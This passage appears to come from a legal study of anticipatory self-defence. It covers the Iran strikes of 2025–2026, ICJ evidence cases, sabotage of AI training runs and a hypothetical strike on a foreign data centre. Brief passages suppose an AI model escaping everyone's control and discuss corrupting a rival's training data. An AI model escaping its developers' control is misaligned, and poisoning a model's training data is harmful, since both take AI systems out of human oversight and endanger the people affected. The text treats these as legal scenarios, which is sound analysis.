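The strictest view is that a state must wait until an attack has begun. This view follows the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51, and it relies on an event that other governments can check. In 2019 ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". But a country that waits might suffer a devastating first attack that it could have prevented. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar, softened the rule by treating an attack as under way once the attacker has irrevocably committed itself, for instance when its fleet has sailed with orders to strike.

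On a second view, states may use force against an imminent attack. Supporters argue that the Charter, by calling the right of self-defence "inherent", preserved the older customary right, including Webster's test. In 2004 the UN's High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of senior figures appointed by the Secretary-General, accepted this view if no other means would deflect the attack and the response was proportionate. If the attack was not imminent, the Panel said, states should take their evidence to the Security Council, since by definition they had time to try persuasion, deterrence or containment. It also feared that allowing one state to strike earlier would mean allowing every state to do so.

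The American law professor Michael Schmitt goes further, arguing that a state may act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack is not close in time. He originally required that the attack be "almost certainly going to occur" and that the attacker have irrevocably committed itself. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles that also loosened the link between imminence and time. Under these principles, a state should consider how probable and how serious the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, and whether the state could stop it later with less collateral damage. Bethlehem wrote them for attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda, so a state that applies them to another government is extending them.

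Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, defends a similar position in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He thinks lawyers have misread Webster by treating imminence as a separate condition rather than one factor in deciding whether force is necessary. He would ask whether the other side has threatened or committed an armed attack or something tantamount to one, whether alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and whether competent intelligence shows that force is needed now. On this reading, a state may strike an adversary that is still building an arsenal if it will soon be too well protected to stop.

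The Bush administration made the broadest claim in the US National Security Strategy of 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It argued that terrorists and hostile states could use weapons of mass destruction without visible preparation, and that the United States should act against such threats even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. This doctrine, called preventive self-defence, would let a state attack any rival whose growing power it feared. Other governments and most lawyers have rejected it. For example, the Security Council condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and many lawyers dismissed the preventive case for invading Iraq in 2003.

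Only the first two views have wide support. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* counts three states that have claimed a right to act in the last window (the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia), and probably a fourth, Israel. Nicholas Tsagourias, who defends the test, replies that nobody should dismiss these states' views merely because other states have not set out their own interpretations of imminence. A bloc's declaration is admittedly only a rough guide to its members' legal views. But custom requires general acceptance, and supporters of a wider right cannot infer that acceptance from the silence of governments whose ministers have declared that Article 51 is restrictive.

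### Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025

On the night of 12–13 June 2025, Israel sent about 200 aircraft to attack Iranian nuclear sites, missile facilities, military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed nuclear sites later that month. Israel's armed forces described their operation as pre-emptive and said Iran was closer than ever to a nuclear weapon. According to media reports, Israeli intelligence believed Iran was making final preparations to test the assembly of a weapon while negotiating with Washington. Israel's ambassador to the UN also claimed to have signs of a coming Iranian attack on several fronts. In a letter to the Security Council, Israel called the operation a last resort, taken in the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons.

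On 12 June the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations. That finding was independent evidence of a breach, but not of a planned attack. Within hours of Israel's first strikes, Marko Milanovic argued that they were almost certainly illegal because Israel had produced no evidence that Iran was about to attack.

Schmitt defended the Israeli strikes on Iran, but had to relax his own test to do so. In 2022 he had rejected Russia's claim of self-defence against Ukraine, saying that the other side must have the capability to attack and have decided to use it. No government claimed in June 2025 that Iran could already attack with a nuclear weapon. Schmitt now thought it reasonable to count a capability that Iran was likely to acquire soon, because it could assemble a weapon quickly and hide it underground.

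Opinio Juris presents this change as the best argument against the last-window test, because nobody can say how near the "near term" must be, how likely the acquisition must be, or how well protected the weapon must be. The criticism is strong, because a test that is relaxed in the first hard case does little to restrain a government that has already decided to strike.

The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen offered a different defence in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*. They agreed that international law does not permit preventive self-defence, but argued that Israel was already at war with Iran. Armed groups supported by Iran had been attacking Israel since October 2023, Iran itself had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and its leaders kept threatening further attacks. On this view, Israel could escalate within the existing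 conflict without showing that a new attack was imminent, though its force still had to be necessary and proportionate.

Milanovic answered that Israeli leaders had described their purpose as stopping a future nuclear attack, not repelling a present one. He also doubted that occasional rockets from armed groups could make it necessary and proportionate to bomb nuclear facilities and kill Iran's military leadership. Shany and Cohen conceded that proportionality was the harder question, and their answer depended partly on intelligence about the nuclear programme that outsiders could not check.

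The United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia condemned the strikes, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

### The joint attack of February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran together and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. American officials gave several reasons, some unrelated to self-defence, such as protecting Iranian protesters. D’Alessandra finds that the attack does not appear to meet the legal standard for individual or collective self-defence.

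| Claim of self-defence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Iran had attacked the United States over decades, and an armed conflict was still going on | The two states were not in active hostilities when the operation began |
| Iran would soon have missiles able to reach the United States | The US Director of National Intelligence testified that Iran "could begin to develop" them before 2035 if it tried |
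| Iran's nuclear programme was a threat | President Trump had said that the June 2025 strikes "obliterated" it |
| Israel was about to attack, and Iran would retaliate against US forces | The United States had planned the attack with Israel |
| The United States was helping to defend Israel | Israel and Iran had observed a ceasefire, if a brittle one, since June 2025 |

Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the fourth claim and later withdrew it. Eliav Lieblich calls it "double preemption" in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*. It requires two predictions, that Israel will attack and that Iran will then strike American bases, and either may be wrong. Lieblich also argues that a state cannot claim self-defence against the response to an attack it is helping to prepare. The United States could have withdrawn its help and pressed Israel to stop, so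 force was not its only option.

Most international lawyers considered the operation unlawful. Shany and Cohen write in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* that, before the operation began, even Schmitt, with two colleagues, had concluded that the justification he entertained in 2025 no longer existed. They also found the theory of an ongoing war harder to defend, because the ceasefires had greatly reduced the fighting and the 2025 strikes had set back the nuclear programme.

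Many Western governments were more forgiving than the lawyers. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours. Germany's Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying it under international law would have little effect. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that it did not comply with the norms but called it justified for global security. Spain opposed the operation, and both Spain and Italy rejected its legality. China and Russia condemned it. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

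These reactions do not show that the law has changed, because several governments that sympathised with the operation either avoided the legal question or conceded the breach.

Shany and Cohen see signs of an older idea, that an act may be illegal but legitimate, or that no law can stop a state from preserving itself against an existential threat. They blame the Security Council's failure to deal with Iran for this. Their warning deserves attention because states with the means to act alone may ignore rules that leave them exposed. But each government decides for itself what threatens its existence, and Russia used similar language about Ukraine.

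### When sabotage is a use of force

A state that wants to stop a training run can sabotage it without bombing the building where it is running. If the sabotage does not amount to a use of force, the state does not need to invoke self-defence, though it may need another justification, such as countermeasures.

No treaty defines when a cyber operation becomes a use of force. Most governments that have addressed the question compare the operation's scale and effects with those of a physical attack. An operation that started a fire or burned out thousands of chips would probably qualify, because a bomb could have done the same, but one that paused a program for an hour would not. Cases in between are harder, such as a shutdown that breaks nothing but leaves hospitals without a service for days. The usual example of an operation with physical effects is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges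 at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, but no state has officially said so.

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI systems. They conclude that this would probably not be a use of force. It could still violate the rule against intervention, which forbids states from coercing each other in matters that each may decide freely. They think a carefully designed operation might avoid violating that rule, depending on the attacker's aim.

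Their analysis assumes that China has not promised to limit its AI development. A state that has accepted a training limit by treaty can no longer say that the size of its training runs is purely its own affair, so the objection based on intervention weakens. The view, held by France, that unauthorised interference with computers violates sovereignty would still apply.

### Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

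One proposal would make such operations a standing policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state racing to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) endangers every rival. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may dominate the other states. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and fear of sabotage would keep states from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the major powers' position.

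They recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance so that nobody misreads an operation. The steps raise different legal questions.

| Step in the proposal | Example | Is it a use of force? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | No |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run so that the model performs badly | Probably not |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, or disabling a cooling system or power plant | Depends on the damage |
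| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre | Yes, and usually an armed attack |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | Usually |

A physical attack under this policy would fail the Caroline test. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to disable a project when any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk. A belief about risk is not evidence of an armed attack, and a project that needs months of training leaves time to try other means. They describe the sabotage as preventive, which places the policy closest to the American strategy of 2002.

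Threatening an attack may itself be unlawful. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that a state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use. A government that publicly threatened to bomb any superintelligence project would therefore risk breaching Article 2(4) before it used any force. A threat to corrupt training data would not be a threat of force, but it might be a threat to commit an unlawful intervention. The state could not justify it as a countermeasure, because no rule currently forbids states from building superintelligence.

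Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that deterrence works through fear and does not need a legal basis. Nuclear powers have relied for decades on threats of doubtful legality, and a credible threat of sabotage might prevent a catastrophe or a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also want rivals to use the threat as leverage for inspections, partly so that nobody disables a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

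The policy might work for those reasons, but it could also fail badly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. If governments believe that the winner could dominate the rest, each has a reason to attack before a rival succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether and think that carefully designed measures might be a better option than racing. A treaty limit would make the milder forms of sabotage easier to justify legally, because exceeding the limit would be a breach that could support countermeasures, but it would not make bombing lawful.

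### The example: bombing the data centre

Suppose State A prepares an air strike on the data centre in State B. Under most of the other doctrines, A's main difficulty was proving that the company had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP. That proof would not be enough to justify the strike as self-defence, because a breach of the AI treaty is not an armed attack.

A would first have to connect the training run to an attack. The run is only computation on B's territory, and nobody is using force against A. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, and the same reasoning applies to B. A could describe the run as preparation for an attack, because a finished model might help B's forces disable A's power grid, and a sufficiently destructive cyberattack can be an armed attack. But a general model also has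 many peaceful uses. Tanks and bombers have far fewer, and states still may not bomb a neighbour's factories just for building them.

A also has no evidence that B intends to attack. The defector can describe what he saw in the data centre, but not what B's government plans to do with the model. Schmitt rejected Russia's claim against Ukraine in 2022 because Ukraine had not decided to attack. B has made no threats, and most lawyers found no imminent attack even in the case of Iran, whose leaders had threatened Israel's destruction for decades.

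A may worry less about B's intentions than about a model that escapes everyone's control. This is the hardest part of A's case, because the law of self-defence assumes that someone is attacking. If a dam bursts and floods the country downstream, hundreds may die, but the flood is an accident, not an armed attack. A runaway model seems closer to the burst dam, at least if B did not release it on purpose.

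Some governments accept self-defence against private armed groups when the state where they operate cannot or will not stop them, and the *Caroline* was helping private rebels. If an escaped model were destroying A's hospitals and power stations, A could answer that the victims need protection whether or not a human is in command. No court or settled practice supports this extension, and critics could object that a program is not a group with aims of its own in any sense the law recognises. Even if states accepted the extension, self-defence would still require an attack that was under way or imminent. A model still in training has attacked nobody, and A's experts can only estimate the chance that it ever will.

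A's best argument on timing rests on the last-window test. If the finished model fills one terabyte, the company could copy it to another country in about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and A might then never find every copy. The end of training could therefore be A's last opportunity to stop the model's spread. Israel made a comparable argument about weapons that Iran could hide underground. But the test in its original form also requires an almost certain attack, and A cannot show one.

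A also has alternatives to an air strike. Those that weaken its plea of necessity, such as asking B for the logs, weaken its claim of self-defence too. A might even be able to pause the job with a cyber operation as a countermeasure. If only a run of a hundred times the limit would be dangerous, A has months to try these alternatives. If A says that it must strike within days, it has to explain why a much smaller model is so dangerous.

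The claim would fail under the first three views of timing. Only the preventive doctrine of 2002 would support it, and very few states accept that doctrine. But if B's armed forces used a finished model to launch destructive attacks on A, or A had reliable evidence that they were about to, A could strike the data centre running the model, provided that nothing less would stop the attack and the strike was proportionate. A would then be defending itself against B's use of the model, whatever the size of the training run.

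Bombing the building on present evidence would therefore be unlawful even if A was right about the training run. The law of countermeasures is less strict, because a real breach can justify the response. B could treat the strike as an armed attack and defend itself by force, and its allies could help. A would owe full reparation, including $500 million for the chips if each costs $25,000 to replace, but payment could not undo the deaths of people in or near the building.

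A cyber operation that only pauses the suspected job would probably not amount to a use of force, so A would need to justify it as a countermeasure or rely on another excuse. If the operation caused a fire or destroyed the chips, A might have to plead self-defence.

The two variants make little difference. If B never joined the treaty, A's claim of self-defence is just as strong, because the right depends on an armed attack and not on the training limit. If no court has jurisdiction, A still has to report the strike to the Security Council and persuade other governments that it faced an attack.

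## How courts test the facts behind a claim of self-defence

A state that claims self-defence decides for itself whether it is under attack, but a court with jurisdiction can examine that decision years later. The state that was struck then has to prove only that the strike happened, which the other side usually admits. The state that used force must prove the facts that justified it, even though it is normally the respondent. The ICJ has ruled on claims of self-defence in three contested cases and rejected all of them.

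### Nicaragua: evidence against an absent government

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting its left-wing government, and for mining its harbours. The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, where other rebels were receiving weapons through Nicaragua. After the court ruled that it had jurisdiction, the United States withdrew from the case in January 1985. It said that much of its evidence was sensitive intelligence, which it would not present in public or to a court that included judges from the Soviet bloc.

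When a state does not appear before the ICJ, Article 53 of the Court's Statute requires the judges to satisfy themselves that the other side's claim is well founded in fact and law before ruling in its favour. They applied this rule in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). They also looked for evidence from the absent United States themselves, and used a State Department report on Nicaragua that it had published but never submitted to them.

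The judges would not treat press reports as proof of a fact, though such reports could corroborate other evidence. They warned that many reports may come from one source, in which case together they are worth no more as evidence than that source. The judges gave most weight to officials' statements that admitted something harmful to their own government's case. American officials' remarks about the contras therefore helped Nicaragua, while the judges were cautious about much of what Nicaragua's own ministers said.

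David MacMichael, a former CIA analyst who testified for Nicaragua, said he knew of no reliable evidence of arms shipments after early 1981. But he helped the American side by conceding that the Nicaraguan government appeared to have been involved before then. The Court found that weapons had passed through Nicaragua intermittently from July 1979 until early 1981. It found too little evidence that there was significant traffic after that date, or that the government was responsible for the traffic in either period.

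The Court held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, so the American claim of self-defence would have failed even with better evidence of the shipments. The judges also did not consider the American measures necessary, because they began months after the Salvadoran rebels' main offensive had failed. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, notes that the Court could find the mining and the attacks on ports disproportionate without knowing exactly how much aid the rebels had received.

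The Court rejected the claim of self-defence by twelve votes to three. Judge Schwebel, an American, dissented because he believed that Nicaragua had supplied the rebels for years and that its ministers had given false testimony. The United States had given up its chance to cross-examine them when it withdrew from the case.

### Oil Platforms: a missile and a mine

During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, both countries laid mines in the Persian Gulf, and neutral ships suffered heavy damage. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States accused Iran of firing it from the Fao peninsula, Iraqi territory that Iran had captured. Three days later American forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms, destroying one almost completely. Iran denied firing the missile and suggested that Iraq had.

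According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003), the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible for attacks on it and that those attacks were grave enough to count as armed attacks. It also had to show that its response was necessary and proportionate, and that the Iranian oil platforms it struck were legitimate military targets. The judges rejected each piece of its evidence that Iran had fired the missile that hit the tanker *Sea Isle City*.

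| American evidence | The judges' response |
|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images of missile sites at Fao | Not clear enough, even with the help of both sides' experts |
| Fragments of missiles from earlier attacks | Suggestive at most, since nobody had recovered pieces of this missile |
| A Kuwaiti officer who saw a missile fly overhead | Unreliable: he testified ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact, and the Arabic text of his statement did not give the missile's direction |
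| A threat by Iran's president three months earlier | Did not show who fired this missile |
| Shipping organisations and a journal that blamed Iran | Secondary evidence from unknown original sources |

The United States bore the burden of proof, and the evidence against Iran was insufficient. The United States therefore lost this point, and the ICJ did not have to decide which country had fired the missile.

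The United States also cited other incidents, including mines and shots at its helicopters. The judges found that, even if Iran was behind all of them, they did not amount to an armed attack on the United States. They reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular tanker, and that nobody had shown that Iran laid the mines specifically to hit American ships. Requiring proof of a specific target is demanding for a state whose ships are sailing through a war between other states, because an indiscriminate attack can do as much damage as a targeted one.

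The evidence in the second incident was stronger. On 14 April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine near Bahrain, injuring ten sailors. Mine-clearing teams found other mines nearby whose serial numbers matched those of Iranian mines, including mines found aboard the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian vessel that American forces had boarded the year before. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It accepted that the mining of a single warship might justify self-defence, but held that the United States had not proved that Iran laid this mine.

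The American defence would have failed even with that proof. Four days after the explosion, American forces attacked two more groups of platforms in an operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The judges considered the operation disproportionate to the mining of one ship, which had killed nobody. They also doubted that attacking any of the platforms was necessary. The United States had often complained to Iran about its mines, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. In the 1987 attack, American forces had hit the second platform only as a "target of opportunity".

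Iran still did not win compensation. The Court's jurisdiction came from a 1955 treaty that protected commerce between the two countries, and the judges found that the attacks had not interfered with that commerce.

### Two rulings on the same day

On 19 December 2005, the ICJ ruled on Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in *Armed Activities*, and another tribunal ruled on the outbreak of war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. Neither accepted the claim of self-defence before it.

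Uganda said it was responding to raids by Ugandan rebels based in eastern Congo, and it accused the Congolese and Sudanese governments of supporting them. The judges found no reliable evidence that the two governments had agreed to attack Uganda, and no satisfactory proof that Congo was involved in the raids. They did not decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by armed groups acting on their own.

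A September 1998 document from Uganda's own military command damaged its case. It listed reasons for keeping troops in Congo, including denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory and preventing a power vacuum. The judges described these aims as essentially preventive, and held that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect its security interests more generally. Uganda had also never reported an armed attack to the Security Council. Roscini adds that Ugandan troops captured airports and towns far from the border, in areas where the rebels did not operate.

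After Uganda's claim of self-defence failed, the ICJ ordered it in 2022 to pay Congo $325 million. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion.

The second ruling came from the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body the two countries set up after their 1998–2000 war. On 12 May 1998, Eritrea had sent at least two brigades, with tanks and artillery, into the area around the town of Badme. It claimed self-defence because Ethiopian forces had killed Eritrean soldiers near the town a few days earlier.

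Eritrea and Ethiopia disagreed about who had started those clashes, but the commissioners did not need to decide, because they held that local encounters between small border units are not an armed attack, even if people die. It also did not matter that Badme might belong to Eritrea, as a boundary commission had ruled in 2002. Ethiopia had been administering the area peacefully, and a state cannot claim self-defence when it uses force to settle a territorial dispute.

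### How convincing must the evidence be?

Two judges who agreed with the outcome in *Oil Platforms* criticised the Court's reasoning. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, Higgins (2003) objected that the Court said who had to prove the armed attack but not what standard of proof applied. Without one, she could not tell why the mine evidence had failed. She considered that evidence "on any test rather weighty", but the Court dealt with it in one paragraph after spending fifteen on the missile evidence.

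Judge Buergenthal made similar criticisms in a separate opinion published by the ICJ (2003). He noted that the Court had asked for "sufficient" evidence about the missile and "conclusive" evidence about the mine without explaining the change. He also objected that the judges had examined each item separately, since several pieces of evidence may together justify a conclusion that none could support alone.

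Lawyers still disagree about what standard of proof the ICJ applies to self-defence claims. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* argues that an implicit standard was emerging from *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*, but that *Armed Activities* made it unclear again. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, finds that the Court adapts the standard to the dispute and is most cautious when important state interests are at stake. This flexibility may protect the Court from accusations of overreach, but governments cannot tell from it how much evidence they need before using force.

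In 2002, the American law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell argued for requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than a balance of probabilities but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Higgins cited the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission as a tribunal that had addressed the standard of proof in detail, but did not choose a standard herself. In its 2003 awards on prisoners of war, the Commission required clear and convincing evidence and refused to apply the higher criminal standard.

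The main argument for a clear and convincing standard is that a mistaken use of force can kill people and start a war, so a state should need more than a slight probability in its favour. If the standard were much higher, however, an attacker could escape responsibility by hiding its role well. The evidence about the *Samuel B. Roberts* might have met the clear and convincing standard, so applying it could have changed the Court's finding on who laid the mine. But "clear and convincing" is a vague phrase, and the standard would not have fixed the other defects in the American case.

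### When a state is wrong about an attack

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter. The United States claimed self-defence, and Iran sued it at the ICJ. The two governments settled in 1996, before any judgment, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal responsibility.

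International law has not settled whether a state is responsible for using force when it reasonably but wrongly believes that it is under attack. On the strict view, Article 51 requires an armed attack to have actually happened. *Oil Platforms* supports this view, because the Court called the necessity requirement "strict and objective" and refused the United States any discretion. A strict rule also keeps the loss from falling on the innocent state, as it does with countermeasures. Without that rule, the innocent state's own right of self-defence would be unclear.

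The opposing argument is that a ship's captain may have only seconds to identify an approaching aircraft. If the law ignored what the captain could reasonably have known, it would require certainty that nobody on the ship could have. After the *Vincennes* incident, several governments, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to accept that such a mistake need not make a state responsible. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to cyber operations written by legal experts, would also judge a state by the information it had when it acted.

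Judge Buergenthal wanted the Court to ask whether the United States had reasonable grounds to believe that Iran had fired the missile. But he based this on a clause of the 1955 treaty that allowed measures necessary to protect a party's "essential security interests", so his opinion gives only limited support for excusing mistakes under the general law of self-defence.

Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested a narrower exception for an honest and reasonable mistake made in an immediate defensive reaction, when there is no time to deliberate. It would cover a captain with seconds to decide, but not a government that planned its strike for a week. It is a sensible compromise, though no court has adopted it. Even if the exception made the strike lawful, the state might still have to compensate the victims, as it may after a successful plea of necessity.

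### Errors made with the help of AI

Militaries already use AI to detect threats and recommend targets. Roscini thinks it may help identify an approaching attack, but doubts that programmers can turn necessity and proportionality into code. Many systems calculate probabilities from patterns in past data, and some give different answers to the same input. A government that relied on a warning from such a system might later be unable to reproduce the warning for a court.

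Suppose a navy deploys armed underwater drones that mistake two passing foreign warships for attackers and sink them. Under a strict rule, the navy's government is responsible even if the mistake was reasonable. If the law excused reasonable mistakes, judges would have to examine whether the government had trained the drones on suitable data, tested them in realistic conditions and protected them against hacking. The government should have to prove that it did, because it holds the records.

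The government has a better excuse if a rival hacked the navy's drones after testing, despite strong security, than if the rival corrupted their training data beforehand, which good testing should have exposed. After such a hack, the government might plead force majeure, an excuse for events beyond a state's control, but not if it had accepted the risk. Drones from two countries could also provoke each other, with each responding as its designers intended. Nobody would then have formed the honest belief about an attack that the proposed exception requires.

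Governments should arguably meet a higher standard when they let a machine fire first, because its designers have months to prevent an error, while a captain may have only seconds. For example, governments could be required to test their systems against rival systems and have their own experts try to hack them.

### Intelligence that a state keeps secret

A state may be unwilling to show good evidence because doing so could expose an informant or reveal what its satellites can detect. Article 43 of the ICJ's Statute requires each side to give the other a copy of every document it submits. The Court can hold hearings in private, but it has no established procedure for relying on evidence that the opposing state is not allowed to see.

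In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce naval orders on grounds of secrecy. The Court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal, but it could not consider what the orders might have contained. Secrecy weakens a state's case more when that state bears the burden of proof. In *Nicaragua*, the United States withheld intelligence, so the judges had to decide without it and it could not support the American defence.

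The American strike on a medicine factory in Sudan shows how little outsiders can establish if no court hears the case. On 20 August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa plant in Khartoum with cruise missiles and claimed self-defence. It said a soil sample from near the plant contained a chemical used to make nerve gas, but did not release the full evidence. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the Council did not. In 1999 the United States unfroze the factory owner's assets after he challenged the freeze in court. Many experts came to doubt that the plant had made chemical weapons, but no tribunal ruled on the strike.

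### The example: A's evidence after a strike

Suppose State A has bombed the data centre and State B sues A at the ICJ. The AI treaty's compromissory clause would probably not cover the bombing, so B would need another basis for jurisdiction, just as Iran relied on the commercial treaty. B would easily prove the strike. A would then have to prove an armed attack, and none of its three pieces of evidence shows one.

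The judges might still have to examine whether the company was training a prohibited model, for instance if A had used a cyber operation short of force and defended it as a countermeasure. The shipping records would probably withstand the court's scrutiny best, especially if A could match the chips' serial numbers to B's company. But both the records and the images, however clear, fit B's explanation as well as A's.

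The defector would face the same questions as the Kuwaiti officer. A should therefore record his account immediately and check the translation. Ten newspaper articles based on his story would add nothing. An admission by one of B's ministers that the company was training a new model would help A much more.

A calculation shows the value of a second, independent source. Suppose that A first puts the probability of a prohibited run at 30%. Images that would look the same whether or not the run took place do not change this. If the defector would be five times as likely to give his account when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 3:7 to 15:7, or about 68%. A second witness of the same quality, with independent knowledge, would raise the probability to about 91%, but one who had only heard the story from the defector would leave it at 68%. A probability of 68% might satisfy a balance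 of probabilities but probably not a clear and convincing standard.

Suppose A also has an intercepted message in which B's technology ministry discusses the run. If A keeps the message secret to protect its source, the judges cannot consider it, and A has only the defector's evidence. If A submits it, B will learn that A can read its messages. A could release a shortened version, but B would question what A had removed. A must therefore decide before it acts whether it would be willing to disclose the message later. Bombing the building could also destroy the logs that would have shown whether A was right.

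A would have a stronger case if a destructive cyberattack had already brought down its power grid. If investigators found code from the company's model in the grid's computers, that evidence would resemble the matching serial numbers on the Iranian mines. But if the company had sold the model or thieves had copied it, someone else could have launched the attack. A would still have to prove that B was responsible, or persuade the judges to accept self-defence against a private group.

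An exception for reasonable mistakes would probably not help A if the chips were only running existing models, because A had days to investigate and its mistake would be about a training run, not an armed attack. An AI system's estimate, based on the images, of a 95% probability of training would not help much either. The judges would ask how often the system had been right about similar buildings, and A may have very few confirmed cases with which to test it.

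If B never joined the treaty, A would still have the same burden of proving self-defence. If no court has jurisdiction, A can keep its intelligence secret without risking an adverse judgment, but it has to persuade other governments to trust evidence they have not seen. B could show them the ruins and say that A had bombed an ordinary commercial data centre.

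## Security Council decisions made without judicial proof

The UN Security Council can respond to a use of force before anyone has examined the facts behind it, whereas a court usually examines them years later. A state that wants the Council to act needs votes more than proof. A decision requires the votes of nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

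### What Articles 39 to 42 allow

Chapter VII of the UN Charter contains the Council's strongest powers. Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 that duty prevails over their obligations under any other treaty.

| Article | What the Council may do |
|---|---|
| 39 | Determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression |
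| 40 | Call for provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse |
| 41 | Impose measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, flights or communications |
| 42 | Use armed force if it considers Article 41 measures inadequate (in practice it authorises willing states, since it has no troops of its own) |

*Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, a United Nations guide to the Council's practice, explains that the Council must make a finding under Article 39 before it takes any enforcement measures. But Chapter VII sets no standard of proof for that finding and assigns no burden of proof. The accused state can usually address the Council, but other members do not have to show it their evidence.

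A threat to the peace need not involve a breach of law. In September 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to the peace, although no state had caused it. This broad definition makes sense for a body that is supposed to prevent wars, because it might act too late if it first had to establish who was at fault. But it also means a state can lose its trade or its rights before anyone has shown that it did something wrong.

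Like the ICJ's provisional measures, those under Article 40 do not affect the parties' "rights, claims, or position". But a state asking the Council for them does not have to show a plausible right or a risk of irreparable harm.

### The limits recognised in Tadić

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Muslims and Croats, was the first person to stand trial before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Council had created in 1993 under Chapter VII. Tadić argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court.

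On 2 October 1995, the appeals judges held that they could examine his argument, because a court may determine its own jurisdiction, and then rejected it. They found that creating the tribunal fell squarely within Article 41, according to a digest by Human Rights Watch. That article mentions trade and transport but not courts, so the judges treated its list as examples.

The judges also said that the Council has wide discretion to decide what threatens the peace, but must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. They did not have to test this limit, because there was a war in the former Yugoslavia and nobody could seriously deny the threat. In a separate opinion published by the ICTY, Judge Li wrote that the tribunal should not have reviewed the Council's decision at all, because whether a threat exists is a political question that judges are not qualified to answer.

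*Tadić* offers little help to a state that the Council has wrongly suspected. The judges reviewed the Council's decision only because their own jurisdiction depended on it, and no court hears appeals from states against Council resolutions. The limit they described is also loose, because a Council that misjudged the facts in good faith would probably still be acting within the Charter's purposes.

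### Lockerbie: sanctions before a trial

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. In November 1991 American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyan intelligence officers, and the American and British governments demanded that Libya hand them over. In January 1992 the Council urged Libya to respond to their requests.

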